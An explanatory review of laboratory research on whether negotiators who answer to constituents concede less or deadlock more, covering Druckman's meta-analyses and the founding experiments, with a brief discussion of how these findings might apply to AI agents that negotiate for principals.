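# Accountability to constituents and toughness in negotiation: the human experiments and what they predict for AI agents

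## What does it mean for a negotiator to answer to constituents?

Many negotiators bargain on behalf of other people. Union officers negotiate wages for their members, diplomats negotiate treaties for their governments, and sales staff negotiate prices for their firms. Social psychologists call these negotiators representatives. Their constituents are the people they bargain for and return to afterwards. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether representatives bargain differently from people with only a private interest at stake. They have mostly expected representatives to be tougher, meaning that they make fewer concessions and reach an impasse more often.

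A concession is a move from one's earlier position towards the other side's, as when a seller who asked for 280 comes down to 260. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement. Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, pooled more than 70 bargaining experiments and found that most experimenters judged compromise by whether the two sides agreed, how far each moved from its opening position, and how long they took. These measures can conflict, since two people may concede slowly for an hour and still agree. Many experimenters also record contentious tactics, meaning threats, fixed commitments, pressure arguments and attempts to dominate. Nearly all of this research takes place in laboratory sessions that last two hours at most, including the briefing and debriefing.

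### Between two groups

Richard Walton and Robert McKersie described the representative's position in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), drawing partly on interviews McKersie held during negotiations between the United Automobile Workers and the International Harvester Company. Walsh recounts in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* that McKersie, then teaching in Chicago, met Seymour Kahan of the union during the negotiations. McKersie asked to sit in on the union's internal meetings to learn how its members decided when to push and when to concede. Kahan refused but agreed to brief him after each meeting, and McKersie held similar interviews with a company representative.

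The idea of intraorganizational bargaining, or reaching consensus within one's own side, came from these conversations. In *Negotiating Transformation*, Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton (1989) describe it alongside three other processes in any labour negotiation. The two sides divide what they cannot both have (distributive bargaining), look for solutions that serve them both (integrative bargaining), and shape each other's attitudes, for instance by building trust. An action that helps one of these processes can harm another. For example, a union officer who opens with an angry speech may unite a divided membership but also convince management that there is nothing to discuss.

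Adams (1976) called the position a boundary role. Its holder works inside an organization but deals with outsiders on its behalf, and so comes under pressure from both. Company negotiators, sales agents and recruiters all hold such roles. Gelfand and Realo (1999), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, credit Adams's model with prompting two decades of research on representatives. Druckman, in *Boundary roles*, traces the concept back to Walton and McKersie, who defined it by the pressure to meet the expectations of both the opponent and the bargainer's own party. According to Druckman, the negotiator has to monitor the other side for signs of movement and his or her own side for signs of what it prefers.

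Druckman's *Boundary role conflict* (1977) presents a formal model in which a negotiator builds a package of terms and tries to make it as valuable as possible by two sets of priorities, the negotiator's own and the constituents'. The model explained a significant part of the variation in people's decisions in experiments. It is helpful because it covers representatives who care a great deal about their constituents' wishes as well as those who hardly care at all. Accountability is one of the things that might plausibly change how much weight a representative gives to those wishes.

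### How experimenters create accountability

Representatives are accountable when they have to justify the result to their constituents, or when constituents will evaluate or reward them for it. Outside the laboratory, the rewards include pay, promotion, recognition and standing in the group. Scholars of public administration use a similar idea. *Accountability and Coalitions* (Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues, 2017) adopts Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

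The standard laboratory manipulation has three parts, which the experimenter announces before the bargaining starts:

1. The representative will have to write a justification of the agreement for the constituents.
2. The constituents will read it and evaluate the representative's performance.
3. The constituents will use that evaluation to decide how much of the reward the representative receives.

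Gelfand and Realo adopted a version from earlier experimenters in which the justification was a one-page essay, the constituent was a single "manager", and the reward was lottery tickets for cash prizes. They told the comparison group that the agreement would be confidential and untraceable to them, that the manager would not evaluate them, and that they and the manager would share the tickets equally.

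Members of the comparison group were also representatives, since half of whatever they won went to somebody else. They did not have to face that person, so a difference between the two groups is an effect of accountability rather than representation. It is harder to tell which part of accountability causes the difference, because the essay, the evaluation and the manager's control over the tickets were all introduced together, and a representative might respond to only one of them. The incentives also differ. Representatives in the comparison group were sure of half the tickets and could gain only by winning more, while those whose share depended on the manager's opinion could also gain by impressing the manager.

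The laboratory version also simplifies accountability in other ways. Bovens's forum can ask questions, whereas the manager in this procedure only reads an essay and writes a verdict. The constituency is one person, whom the representative has known for ten minutes. A union officer who has lived among the members for twenty years is more fully accountable to them and may well feel stronger pressure, though these experiments cannot show whether that is so.

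A representative can also be accountable for different things: the result, such as how much the constituents got (outcome accountability), or how he or she negotiated, such as whether he or she found out what the other side needed before making an offer (process accountability). The standard manipulation leans towards outcome accountability, because the essay has to explain and justify the agreement.

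### Four conditions that studies often mix

Suppose a tenants' association sends one of its members to settle next year's rents with the landlord. She represents the other tenants if the rent she accepts binds them. She is accountable to them if she must defend that rent at a meeting where they can thank, blame or replace her. She is under constituent surveillance if they sit in the room and watch her bargain. If they vote before the talks to refuse any increase, they have told her what they want.

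Each of these can occur without the others. The tenants might give her a firm instruction and never ask what came of it. Or they might give her no instruction but hold a heated meeting when she returns, so she has to guess beforehand what will please them.

Hawkish constituents urge their representative to be competitive, and dovish constituents urge their representative to be conciliatory. Their wishes may change the representative's orientation, meaning whether he or she approaches the negotiation cooperatively or competitively. But a negotiator can also arrive with an orientation that constituents did not influence, and an experimenter can assign one in the instructions.

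Experimenters have often changed several of these conditions at once. The studies that Druckman groups under representation compare negotiators who bargain for a group they are accountable to with negotiators who bargain only for themselves. That differs from comparing two representatives when only one has to face the constituent, and a weak effect in either comparison would not prove a weak effect in the other. His visibility category also combines different conditions, since it includes both negotiators whose teammates watch them and negotiators who bargain in front of other onlookers, such as strangers they do not answer to.

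Robert Blake and Jane Mouton concluded from experiments published in the early 1960s, at the beginning of the field, that representatives compete because they are loyal to their group. Druckman objects that other things varied together with representation in those studies: how the representatives had prepared, the attitude they brought to the negotiation, the messages they received from constituents, and whether the problem allowed any outcome between winning and losing. Preparation is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Someone who represents a group has usually planned a strategy with it first, and a person who has just helped write a list of demands may defend it even if no one will ask about it later.

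The history of the US Congress shows that constituents can hold a negotiator accountable without watching the bargaining. King and Zeckhauser (1999) report in *Legislators as Negotiators* that before 1970 Congress left most votes unrecorded and kept television and radio out of committee hearings. By the end of the decade, it had opened all committee hearings and votes to the public. Voters could remove a legislator at the next election both before and after the change, but afterward they could also see the bargaining. That gave them more control over legislators, since voters can punish only what they know about.

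King and Zeckhauser expect this to push legislators towards acting as delegates, who do what constituents want at each moment, and away from acting as trustees, who do what they judge best for constituents in the long run. They cite an experiment in which Lee Sigelman and colleagues (1992) described both types to voters. The voters said they preferred trustees but rewarded delegates in a simulated vote. This is decent evidence about voters. King and Zeckhauser also suggest that legislators may find it harder to agree when the public is watching, but they support this only with their own reasoning.

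### What a refusal to concede costs

Whether toughness helps or harms depends a good deal on what the two sides are bargaining over. Two invented examples show why.

In a distributive task, one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, a seller might accept no less than 200 for a machine, and a buyer might pay no more than 300. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale, and they negotiate over how to divide the 100 difference. At a price of 250, each gains 50, while at 280 the seller gains 80 and the buyer 20. The joint outcome, the sum of both sides' payoffs, is 100 at any price in the range and 0 without a sale.

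Suppose the seller demands 280 and refuses to move. If the buyer gives in, the seller gains 80, which is 30 more than from an even split, and the buyer gets 30 less. If the buyer walks away, both get nothing. On average, the seller does better by refusing than by splitting evenly only if the buyer gives in more than 62.5 per cent of the time, because 0.625 × 80 = 50. If the buyer gives in 70 per cent of the time, the seller averages 56 and the buyer 14. The seller's constituents then have reason to be content with their representative, even though the two sides together average 70 when they could have had 100.

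An integrative task has several issues that matter unequally to the two sides. For example, issue A is worth 80 to the buyer and 20 to the seller, and issue B is the reverse. The two sides can split an issue evenly, or one side can take all of it.

| Result | Buyer | Seller | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Seller gives way on both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
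| Buyer takes A, seller takes B | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Here a refusal to concede can leave both sides worse off even when they reach agreement. If each insists on at least half of everything, they settle at 50 each. Neither has given in and both may be satisfied, but their combined total is 60 lower than it could have been. To reach 80, the buyer has to give up the remaining half of issue B, worth 10, in return for the other half of issue A, worth 40. The seller makes the opposite trade for the same gain. Each side can still hold out for all of the issue it values more, as long as it is willing to trade the other. Being firm on every issue at once, or not saying which issue matters more, blocks the trade. The trade is also awkward to report, because the buyer's representative has to explain a total loss on issue B to people who may not know how little it was worth.

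Trades of roughly this kind happen outside the laboratory. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues describe one at Xerox, which had announced that it would subcontract about 150 jobs. Its union answered that it could not cooperate with the company's employee involvement programme while members lost their work. The two sides set up a team of hourly employees with six months to look for savings. The team found more than the $3 million needed to keep the work in house, but the savings required changes to work rules and other matters in the contract. Union and management then agreed to those changes in collective bargaining.

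The same researchers describe an impasse at the Maine Central railroad. The union turned down a large early retirement plan, and management concluded that the employees were not serious about change. The union then went on strike, and management ran the railroad with replacement workers. Participants who reach an impasse in an experiment usually earn nothing and go home, but this impasse left both sides in a dispute that neither had fully foreseen.

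### Why the question now arises for AI agents

AI agents, software systems that act for a person or organization (the agent's principal), have begun to do some of this bargaining. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts, and companies have yet to work out how much authority to give them. PuroMarketing's *Por qué el comercio basado en agentes de inteligencia artificial cambiará* (2026) reports that in a trial at the AI developer Anthropic, agents built on its Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 employees and closed almost two hundred deals. A principal can instruct such an agent to bargain hard, much as hawkish constituents instruct a representative. A developer can also train an agent to satisfy its principals, which looks more like evaluation, except that it comes before the negotiation. *Claude’s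 Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, names Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as Claude's principals, and asks for helpfulness that goes beyond naively following instructions or pleasing the user. It is not obvious which of the four conditions, if any, applies when an agent trained this way bargains for someone, so it is also not obvious which of the human findings should carry over.

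## Do accountable representatives concede less and reach more impasses?

Most early experimenters found that representatives who have to answer to constituents concede less, though often only slightly. The evidence that they take longer to agree is mixed, and there is very little evidence that they reach an impasse more often. Later reviewers tend to treat these findings as one. Gelfand and Realo, for example, write that accountability makes bargainers more reluctant to concede and more contentious, and that both make agreement harder to reach. That is plausible, but experiments that measure only concessions can't show whether impasses become more common.

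### Blake and Mouton's contests

Deadlock was most conspicuous in the experiments of Blake and Mouton. Blake (1961), in *From Industrial Warfare to Collaboration*, describes 30 experiments with about 1,000 adults from industrial organizations, in more than 150 groups. The members of each group first spent 10 to 13 hours together, long enough to develop goals, habits and a pecking order. The experimenters then paired the groups to compete. Each group wrote its own solution to a problem that everyone knew, studied the other group's solution and questioned its authors. Representatives then met to decide which solution was better.

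Blake and Mouton measured whether the representatives could agree on a winner. According to Blake, deadlock was the most likely result, but he does not say how many contests ended that way. An impartial judge then chose the winner, usually without much hesitation. Blake concludes that loyalty had overwhelmed the representatives' judgment. Representatives who conceded would have looked like traitors to their group, and a deadlock let them avoid that.

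Blake's own results suggest a simpler explanation, that representatives sincerely preferred their own group's solution. Group members generally rated their own solution above the other one, almost regardless of quality. Once they all felt sure they understood both solutions, the experimenters tested them, and the items they missed most often were the ones that both solutions contained. Blake had seen something similar in industry, where one management's summary of a union's demands listed 62 differences and left out 162 points of agreement. A representative with such a one-sided view would vote for their own group's solution even in a secret ballot, so the deadlocks are weak evidence that representatives were worried about what their constituents would say.

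Blake also describes no comparison group of people who represented nobody, so Druckman's objection applies, and joint preparation or the win-or-lose rule might have caused the deadlocks. A union officer negotiating wages can come down from 6 per cent to 5 per cent, but these representatives could concede only by declaring the other group the winner. The contests are therefore evidence about deadlock under an unusual rule, but not about how much representatives concede when they can do so a little at a time.

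Blake defended the rule in the same lecture, before Druckman had criticised it. He accepted that experiments that let groups compromise might in some ways be closer to real labour relations. But he wanted a conflict strong enough to study, and he suspected that many union-management relationships that looked healthy were only uneasy truces. This is a fair reason to study win-lose contests, but it does not help separate the effect of the contest from the effect of representing a group. When Blake and Mouton reviewed the field in 1989, they still concluded that membership of a group "exerts a vast influence" on individuals' behaviour.

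Their advice to practitioners was more careful than that conclusion. In *Reactions to Intergroup Competition Under Win-Lose Conditions* (Blake and Mouton, 1961), they blame an industrial ethic for making groups approach each other as rivals and argue that a problem-solving approach can replace it. Blake recommends in his lecture that each group bring several possible solutions instead of one fixed position, and that representatives go back to their constituents often so that everyone's views can shift together. He reports that his methods worked in four union-management disputes, but he doesn't compare these with disputes that went on as before. If he was right, negotiators can deadlock less often while still representing their groups.

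### Representation without the contest

In *Dogmatism, prenegotiation experience, and simulated group representation as determinants of dyadic behavior*, Druckman (1967) tried to separate these influences. Pairs of participants simulated a collective bargaining session, with each person assigned to the union or company side based on an extreme score on a scale of attitudes to labour and management. Druckman independently varied whether negotiators represented a simulated organization or only themselves, how they prepared, and how dogmatic they were according to a questionnaire. This gave eight combinations with 15 replications each, or 120 in all. Every kind of preparation occurred both with and without representation, so an effect of preparation could not be mistaken for an effect of representation.

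Representation made almost no difference to how much negotiators yielded. Druckman later converted the statistics from this and other experiments into an effect size r, a correlation from -1 to 1 that states how strongly an experimental condition is related to behaviour. For a comparison of two conditions the conversion is

r = √(F / (F + df)).

F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and df, the degrees of freedom, grows with sample size. In this experiment F was 0.259 and df was 112, so r was 0.05. A positive r means that representatives yielded less. The square of r is the share of the variation that the condition accounts for, here about a quarter of one per cent. The orientation that negotiators had reported beforehand was more strongly related to yielding, at 0.21.

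This is good evidence that merely being labeled a representative has little effect, but it is weaker evidence about accountability. As Druckman points out, the representatives in this experiment did not answer to any superiors, and no teammates watched them. The organization they spoke for existed only on paper. Druckman also chose participants with extreme views about unions, who might fight hard whether or not they represent anyone, so there may have been little room for an effect.

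Preparation did not matter much in this experiment either, which is a problem for the argument that it explains Blake and Mouton's results. It mattered far more in *Prenegotiation experience* (Druckman, 1968), where participants again played union or company representatives. Some discussed the issues informally with teammates or studied them with an opposing representative, while others prepared formal positions. Participants yielded less after planning a strategy than after studying the issues, with effects of 0.48 in two comparisons. Druckman attributes the contrast with 1967 to his instructions, which were vague about how to prepare in the first experiment and precise in the second. Blake and Mouton's groups spent hours writing a single solution to defend, so they seem much more like the 1968 participants who planned a strategy.

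Neil Vidmar (1971) found that groups whose members negotiated as representatives yielded less than groups whose members merely discussed the issue (r = 0.29), which seemed to contradict Druckman's result. Vidmar tried to explain the difference, and Druckman (1971), in *On the effects of group representation*, replied that Vidmar had misunderstood the earlier procedure. After comparing how the two experiments had created their conditions, Druckman concluded that neither clearly showed an effect of representation as such. People who believe they are negotiating may expect to haggle, while people in a discussion may expect to reach a shared view, so Vidmar's groups could have differed even if nobody had represented anyone.

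The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. With a sample of Druckman's size, an observed r of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about -0.13 to 0.23. For Vidmar's sample, the range is about 0.07 to 0.47. A true effect of 0.15, for example, would fit both experiments, and the rest of the gap could be chance.

### Leaders and their delegates

*Negotiation in Leader and Delegate Groups* (Hermann and Kogan, 1967) compared group delegates with group leaders, rather than with people who spoke for themselves. It examined ten groups of leaders and ten groups of delegates, matched on their initial positions. Hermann and Kogan expected leaders to finish sooner and deadlock less often because leaders have more authority and flexibility, but neither prediction held.

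However, Druckman notes that delegates' negotiations tended to be either short or long, while leaders' fell in between, a difference the average time doesn't show. Delegates who took longer were less satisfied with their leaders and less committed to the decisions their own side had made. A poor relationship with their leader may have slowed them down, or a long and frustrating negotiation may have made them think less of their leader.

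Delegates were also more likely to compromise and end near the average of their initial positions. Leaders more often adopted one party's position, and overall they moved towards accepting more risk. It is therefore surprising that Druckman lists this experiment among the clearest cases of representatives yielding less (r = 0.39).

Suppose two negotiators start four points apart on a scale. If they meet in the middle, each moves two points. If one gives way completely, that person moves four and the other none. The total is four points either way, so delegates who meet halfway have not conceded less overall than leaders who adopt one side's view. The 0.39 may instead reflect the leaders' shift towards risk, since delegates stayed close to their starting average. If so, it is evidence that leaders influenced each other more than delegates did, which is how Hermann and Kogan interpreted their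 results, but not that representatives are tougher with the other side.

The negative finding on deadlocks also deserves some caution, because Hermann and Kogan studied only twenty groups and could have missed quite a large difference. If each group could only agree or deadlock, then even deadlocks in two of the ten leader groups and six of the ten delegate groups would not have been a statistically significant difference by the usual standard.

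Kogan returned to the question two years later and did find an effect. In *Negotiation by Leaders in the Presence of Their Delegates*, Kogan, Lamm and Trommsdorff (1969) divided eight people at a time into four pairs and randomly made one member of each pair the leader and the other the delegate. The participants worked on choice dilemmas, which are short stories about someone choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one. For example, an engineer might be wondering whether to leave a secure job for a new firm, and the participants decide how likely success should be before he takes the chance. Each pair first agreed on answers to half of the dilemmas. Then either the four leaders negotiated common answers to all of them while their delegates watched, or the four delegates negotiated while their leaders watched.

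Delegates failed to reach a consensus more often than leaders did, and they consulted their partners more. This is the most direct evidence from the period that a representative's position can cause impasses. Because the roles were assigned at random, differences in personality are an unlikely explanation. But the leaders also had a partner watching them, with whom they had made half the decisions. The experiment therefore compares people who answer to a superior with people who answer to a subordinate. It doesn't show whether delegates would also have deadlocked more often than people with no partner. Consultation could also have contributed, if partners talked delegates out of concessions they were about to make.

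### When constituents evaluate the result

Richard Klimoski (1972) came closer to testing accountability itself. He compared negotiators whose constituents would evaluate their performance with negotiators whose constituents would not. Those facing an evaluation yielded less. The effect was small (r = 0.16, or about 2.5 per cent of the variation), but the experiment was larger than the others. Klimoski also found that negotiators who had only studied the issues took about as long as those who had planned a strategy. Druckman suggests this may be because both kinds of preparation had produced equally cohesive groups.

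Alan Benton (1972) also compared accountable representatives with unaccountable ones, in a distributive task. According to Gelfand and Realo, the accountable representatives took longer to finish, rejected more offers, made fewer concessions and ended with more unequal results. They seem to have fought harder over how to divide the gains, and in some pairs one side must have held out better than the other, because two equally stubborn people who slowly worked their way to the middle would get equal results. Deadlocks are an unlikely explanation for the inequality, because two people who both earn nothing also have equal results.

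The last column of the table is calculated from the statistics that Druckman's review reports for five of the early experiments. It is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the condition had no effect.

| Experiment | Conditions compared | Statistic | df | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Druckman, 1967 | Representing a simulated organization, or only oneself | F = 0.259 | 112 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
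| Hermann and Kogan | Delegates, or leaders | t = 1.81 | 18 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Vidmar | Negotiating as a representative, or discussing | F = 7.12 | 80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Klimoski | Constituents evaluate the performance, or do not | F = 4.68 | 184 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Benton | Accountable to constituents, or not | F = 2.95 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Only Vidmar's and Klimoski's experiments found a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). Benton's result would be significant in a one-tailed test, and his experiment was fairly small, so it is better read as weak support than as a failure. Hermann and Kogan's result has the largest r in the table but is the hardest to interpret. Klimoski's result deserves the most weight because his comparison changed what constituents would do afterwards without also turning a discussion into a negotiation.

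Druckman counted several things as yielding, including moves during the bargaining, the final outcome, and negotiators' stated willingness to compromise, so these figures do not all describe concessions in the narrow sense. A negotiator who tells the experimenter that they would rather not compromise may still do so once the other side makes an offer.

Gelfand and Realo cite Klimoski and Ronald Ash (1974) as further evidence that accountable negotiators are reluctant to concede in distributive tasks, but they give no figures, and Druckman does not include the experiment in his review. Its result agrees with Klimoski's earlier one but adds no information about the size of the effect.

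Robert Frey and Stacy Adams (1972) studied negotiators who were in conflict with both their own group and the other side. Druckman uses their comparison of opponents who seemed exploitative with opponents who seemed cooperative, so he classifies the experiment under orientation, not representation. The effects on four measures of yielding were 0.47, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.25. Their average is larger than the effect of constituents' evaluation in Klimoski's experiment. A representative who refuses to concede may therefore be reacting to the opponent.

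Later experiments have reproduced the basic pattern. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that people who negotiate alone respond competitively when they are accountable to constituents. But accountability does not always have an effect of its own. In the dissertation *The influence of conflict of interest, value dissensus, and accountability*, 96 men negotiated in pairs, representing two factions on a committee for prisoners' services. They had $40,000 to divide among four programmes. The hypothesis was that highly accountable pairs would find it hardest to reach a balanced compromise, take longest, and leave the most money unallocated.

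The main finding was instead that pairs struggled when their factions' interests conflicted sharply, but only when accountability was high. When accountability was low, the conflict made little difference to the funding they agreed on. This suggests that accountable representatives hold firm on what their constituents stand to gain or lose, rather than on everything, and may have little reason to hold firm when the two factions want compatible things.

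### How much of this is evidence about impasses?

Only two of the eight founding studies, Blake and Mouton's and Hermann and Kogan's, have a finding on impasses reported in their own summaries or in the reviews by Druckman and by Gelfand and Realo. Blake and Mouton's representatives usually deadlocked, but their contest left no room for compromise and the study had no comparison group. Hermann and Kogan's delegates did not deadlock more often than leaders. None of these accounts gives an impasse rate, so they don't show how large any effect of accountability was. The experiment by Kogan and colleagues did find more deadlocks among delegates, but its summary gives no rate either. Vidmar, Klimoski, Benton and the others may well have counted failed negotiations, but later reviewers cite them for other results.

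Druckman's review reflects the same gap. He sorted experiments by whether they measured yielding or time to resolution, with no separate category for impasse, and dropped any outcome that fewer than four studies had measured. His figures may include some failures to agree, counted as not yielding, but a reader could not separate these from small differences in concessions.

Impasses can also distort the evidence on how long pairs take to agree. If a pair never agrees, the experimenter has to leave it out or assign it an arbitrary time. Druckman describes an experiment on deadlines in which Samuel Komorita and Marc Barnes (1969) gave pairs 12 rounds to agree and recorded a 13 for those that had not, so pairs close to a deal got the same score as pairs far from one. Leaving failed pairs out could be worse, because if accountability makes the most stubborn pairs fail, the remaining pairs will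 be the more flexible ones and accountable representatives will look quicker than they are.

Benton found longer negotiations, but Hermann and Kogan found no average difference in time. The largest effect of representation on time that Druckman found (r = 0.56) came from an experiment he ran with Daniel Solomon and Kenneth Zechmeister (1972), in which children divided resources for a team or for themselves. The children's teammates were present, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from having a team and how much from being watched by it.

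Later research on property sales provides somewhat firmer evidence that intermediaries raise the risk of impasse. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* reports that negotiations failed more often with an agent than when buyer and seller dealt directly, but that sales involving an agent closed at higher prices. This looks like the trade-off expected from a tough representative, who gets more from completed deals but loses some others.

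But besides changing accountability, an agent in most property sales takes a commission, which alone can prevent a sale. Suppose a seller needs at least 200 and a buyer will pay at most 210. If they deal directly, they can agree on any price from 200 to 210. If an agent charges the seller 15, the seller needs at least 215, and no price will satisfy both sides, however willing the agent is to concede.

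## How large is the effect when the studies are pooled?

Across the experiments that Druckman pooled in 1993, representatives conceded less than people who bargained for themselves, with a modest average effect of r = 0.24. How negotiators prepared and whether they approached the task competitively had larger effects. Results varied between experiments, and in one of them representatives conceded considerably more than people who bargained for themselves.

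### How Druckman combined the experiments

A meta-analysis is a statistical summary of many studies of one question. Druckman designed his partly to test Blake and Mouton's claim about the influence of group membership. He reasoned that if they were right, representation should have a larger average effect than other features of a negotiation. He sorted experiments published between 1966 and 1991 into eight categories: representation, visibility, preparation, the negotiator's orientation, the opponent's strategy, the distance between opening positions, the importance of the issues, and time pressure.

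He could use an experiment only if it compared two conditions and reported an F, a t or a chi-square, or enough data to calculate one. This ruled out comparisons of three or more conditions, however well designed. He then converted each statistic to a correlation. The formula for F is the one already given, and the other two are

r = √(t² / (t² + df)) and r = √(χ² / N),

where N is the number of observations. For example, Gruder (1971) compared accountable with unaccountable bargainers on two measures. An F of 5.30 with 88 degrees of freedom gives 0.24, and a chi-square of 11.21 with 96 observations gives 0.34. Druckman averaged such results so that each experiment counted once, which gives Gruder's a value of 0.29. He then averaged across the experiments in a category, about a dozen in the case of representation.

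Journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. Druckman addressed this with the fail-safe N, the number of missing experiments, averaging no effect, that it would take to make a combined result non-significant at the 0.01 level. He turned each experiment's p-value into a z score, added the scores, and divided by the square root of the number of experiments, k. Missing experiments with no effect add nothing to the sum but make the divisor larger. The combined score therefore falls below 2.33, the threshold for significance, once their number exceeds

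(Σz / 2.33)² − k.

For instance, if ten experiments each had a z score of 1.5, it would take more than 31 missing experiments to cancel the result. Druckman found that it would take more than 50 to cancel the effect of orientation, and likewise for preparation and initial distance. The importance of the issues had no significant effect to begin with.

A high fail-safe N is much more reassuring about whether an effect exists than about its size. In the same example, ten missing experiments would halve the average effect and still leave it significant. The formula also assumes that the missing experiments found no effect on average, but some may have found the opposite effect.

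### How big is 0.24?

The first column of figures in the table comes from the 1993 analysis and concerns yielding, and the other two columns are calculated from the first. The standardised difference is the gap between the averages of two groups of equal size, measured in standard deviations, and equals 2r / √(1 − r²).

| Category | r | Share of variation | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
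| Negotiator's orientation | 0.39 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Preparation | 0.39 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Visibility | 0.28 | 8% | 0.58 |
| Representation | 0.24 | 6% | 0.49 |
| Importance of the issues | 0.13 | 2% | 0.26 |

Suppose that people who negotiate for themselves come down from their opening price by 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A standardised difference of about 0.5 means representatives would come down by about 30 on average. If concessions follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the people negotiating for themselves would concede more than the average representative.

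Suppose half of all negotiators are representatives, and the whole group is split at the median into those who yielded less and those who yielded more. If the correlation between being a representative and being in the less yielding half is 0.24, that half contains 62 per cent of the representatives and 38 per cent of the others. The difference is useful for choosing who should negotiate, but it's a poor basis for predicting what any one representative will do.

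Druckman points out that effects of this size are common in related research. He cites averages from other meta-analyses, including 0.25 to 0.40 for influences on team performance and 0.26 for flight simulator training.

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) lowers the average considerably, because it found an effect of −0.46 when the negotiators had a cooperative orientation, meaning that representatives yielded more. Without that result, the average rises to 0.30, and representation moves from seventh to sixth of the eight categories, just above visibility. The average effect of representation on the time negotiators took to agree was 0.26, or 0.31 without Hermann and Kogan's small negative result. That was also weak compared with the effect of time pressure, which was 0.43.

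I would not read too much into the higher figures, though, because Druckman gave small and large experiments the same weight. The three smallest experiments on representation have effects between 0.39 and 0.53, while the two largest, by Klimoski and by Druckman in 1967, have effects of only 0.16 and 0.05. Weighting the eleven positive results by their degrees of freedom lowers their average from about 0.30 to 0.24, and adding Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's result would lower it further. The small published experiments would also tend to show large effects if journals had rejected the small ones that didn't. The true average for experiments of this kind is therefore probably a little under 0.24.

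### What changed in the journal version

Druckman's 1994 journal version of the analysis used nine categories instead of eight, separating accountability from representation. Orientation, preparation, time pressure and initial distance had the strongest effects. Representation, accountability and the opponent's strategy had significantly weaker effects, although the opponent's strategy had been close to the strongest group in 1993. Visibility fell from just above representation to the bottom, alongside the importance of the issues. The top and bottom of the ranking are thus fairly stable, but the order in the middle depends on which experiments one includes and how one categorizes them.

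Druckman also reports that strong pressure on representatives to be accountable did not increase the size of the effects. But the 1993 list suggests that accountability does matter beyond representation. Four of its positive results come from comparing accountable with unaccountable bargainers, and these average 0.26. The other seven, most of which compare representatives with people speaking for themselves, average 0.34. Weighted by degrees of freedom, the two averages are nearly the same, at 0.22 and 0.26.

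In some of the accountability experiments, such as Benton's, both groups were representatives, so the effect of accountability was in addition to any effect of representation. Representation had almost no effect in Druckman's 1967 experiment, where representatives answered to no superiors. Accountability may therefore cause much of the effect in both categories, and extra pressure may add little once representatives expect to have to answer for the result. But including Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's result, which also concerns accountability, would lower the average of the accountability comparisons to 0.11, so even this effect depends heavily on the circumstances.

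The 1994 analysis has a clearer result for orientation, which had an especially strong effect when constituents or the experimenter communicated it to the negotiator. The strongest example in the 1993 analysis is Organ (1971), in which constituents who outranked the negotiators told them just before the talks whether to be cooperative or competitive. The effect on yielding was 0.66, or about 44 per cent of the variation. That is about three times the effect in Druckman's 1967 experiment, where negotiators only reported their own orientation. Constituents' instructions can evidently matter far more than merely having constituents.

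### Strong and weak experiments

To find out why experiments on the same question gave different answers, Druckman compared the procedures of the strongest and weakest ones in each category. For representation, he concluded that negotiators may be less willing to compromise under four conditions:

- Their teammates are present during the bargaining.
- They answer to people above them in a hierarchy.
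- There is no obvious compromise that would satisfy both the opponent and their own side.
- They approach the task competitively.

All four are plausible. A representative who accepts an obvious compromise, such as an even split, can defend it to constituents more easily than one who accepts an arbitrary figure. A representative who answers to superiors usually has less freedom to depart from instructions and more to fear from a bad review.

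The evidence is thin, however. The experiment with teammates present, by Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister, also used children, and it differed in many other ways from the experiments that found weaker effects. The evidence on hierarchy comes from Hermann and Kogan's experiment, where the leaders' shift towards risk may explain the result. The same experiment seems to conflict with the third condition. Druckman concludes that representatives are tougher when no option lets them reach agreement without compromising too much, yet he partly attributes this experiment's strong effect to such an option.

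Some of the differences may be due to chance. The eleven positive correlations vary about as much as they would by chance if every experiment had the same true effect (Q = 11.0 on 10 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.35). The strongest result, 0.53, has only 15 degrees of freedom, so it is compatible with a true effect anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.81.

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's effect of −0.46 is too far from the rest to attribute to chance, even if their experiment was small, so orientation is the best supported of the four conditions. Druckman presented all four as hypotheses for further experiments.

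### Several pressures at once

Outside the laboratory, representatives often plan a strategy with their side, receive instructions, and then negotiate under public scrutiny. Druckman tried to measure the combined effect of these conditions in a simulation. Scientists and diplomats played delegates to a conference on setting up an international commission to regulate industrial emissions. The conference had four stages, from planning to endgame. Druckman designed one version to encourage compromise. At the planning stage, for instance, delegates were only advisers, studied the issues instead of preparing a strategy, and held positions with no link to national ideology. In the opposite version, they were primary representatives, prepared a strategy, and held positions tied to ideology. The endgame had a deadline, light media coverage and a mediator's proposal in the first version, and none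 of these in the second.

The difference in yielding between these two conditions was 0.59, against an average of 0.31 for the 70 single-variable comparisons in the meta-analysis. These figures correspond to 35 per cent and 10 per cent of the variation explained.

Druckman takes this as evidence that single-variable experiments understate how much the same pressures matter in combination. He is surely right to some extent, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The simulation used six of the eight variables from the meta-analysis and added ten others, such as the mediator's proposal and the attractiveness of walking away. Druckman also set every variable to push in the same direction, which seldom happens in real circumstances. Participants in the simulation answered a questionnaire about described situations, whereas most of the pooled experiments had people bargain with each other.

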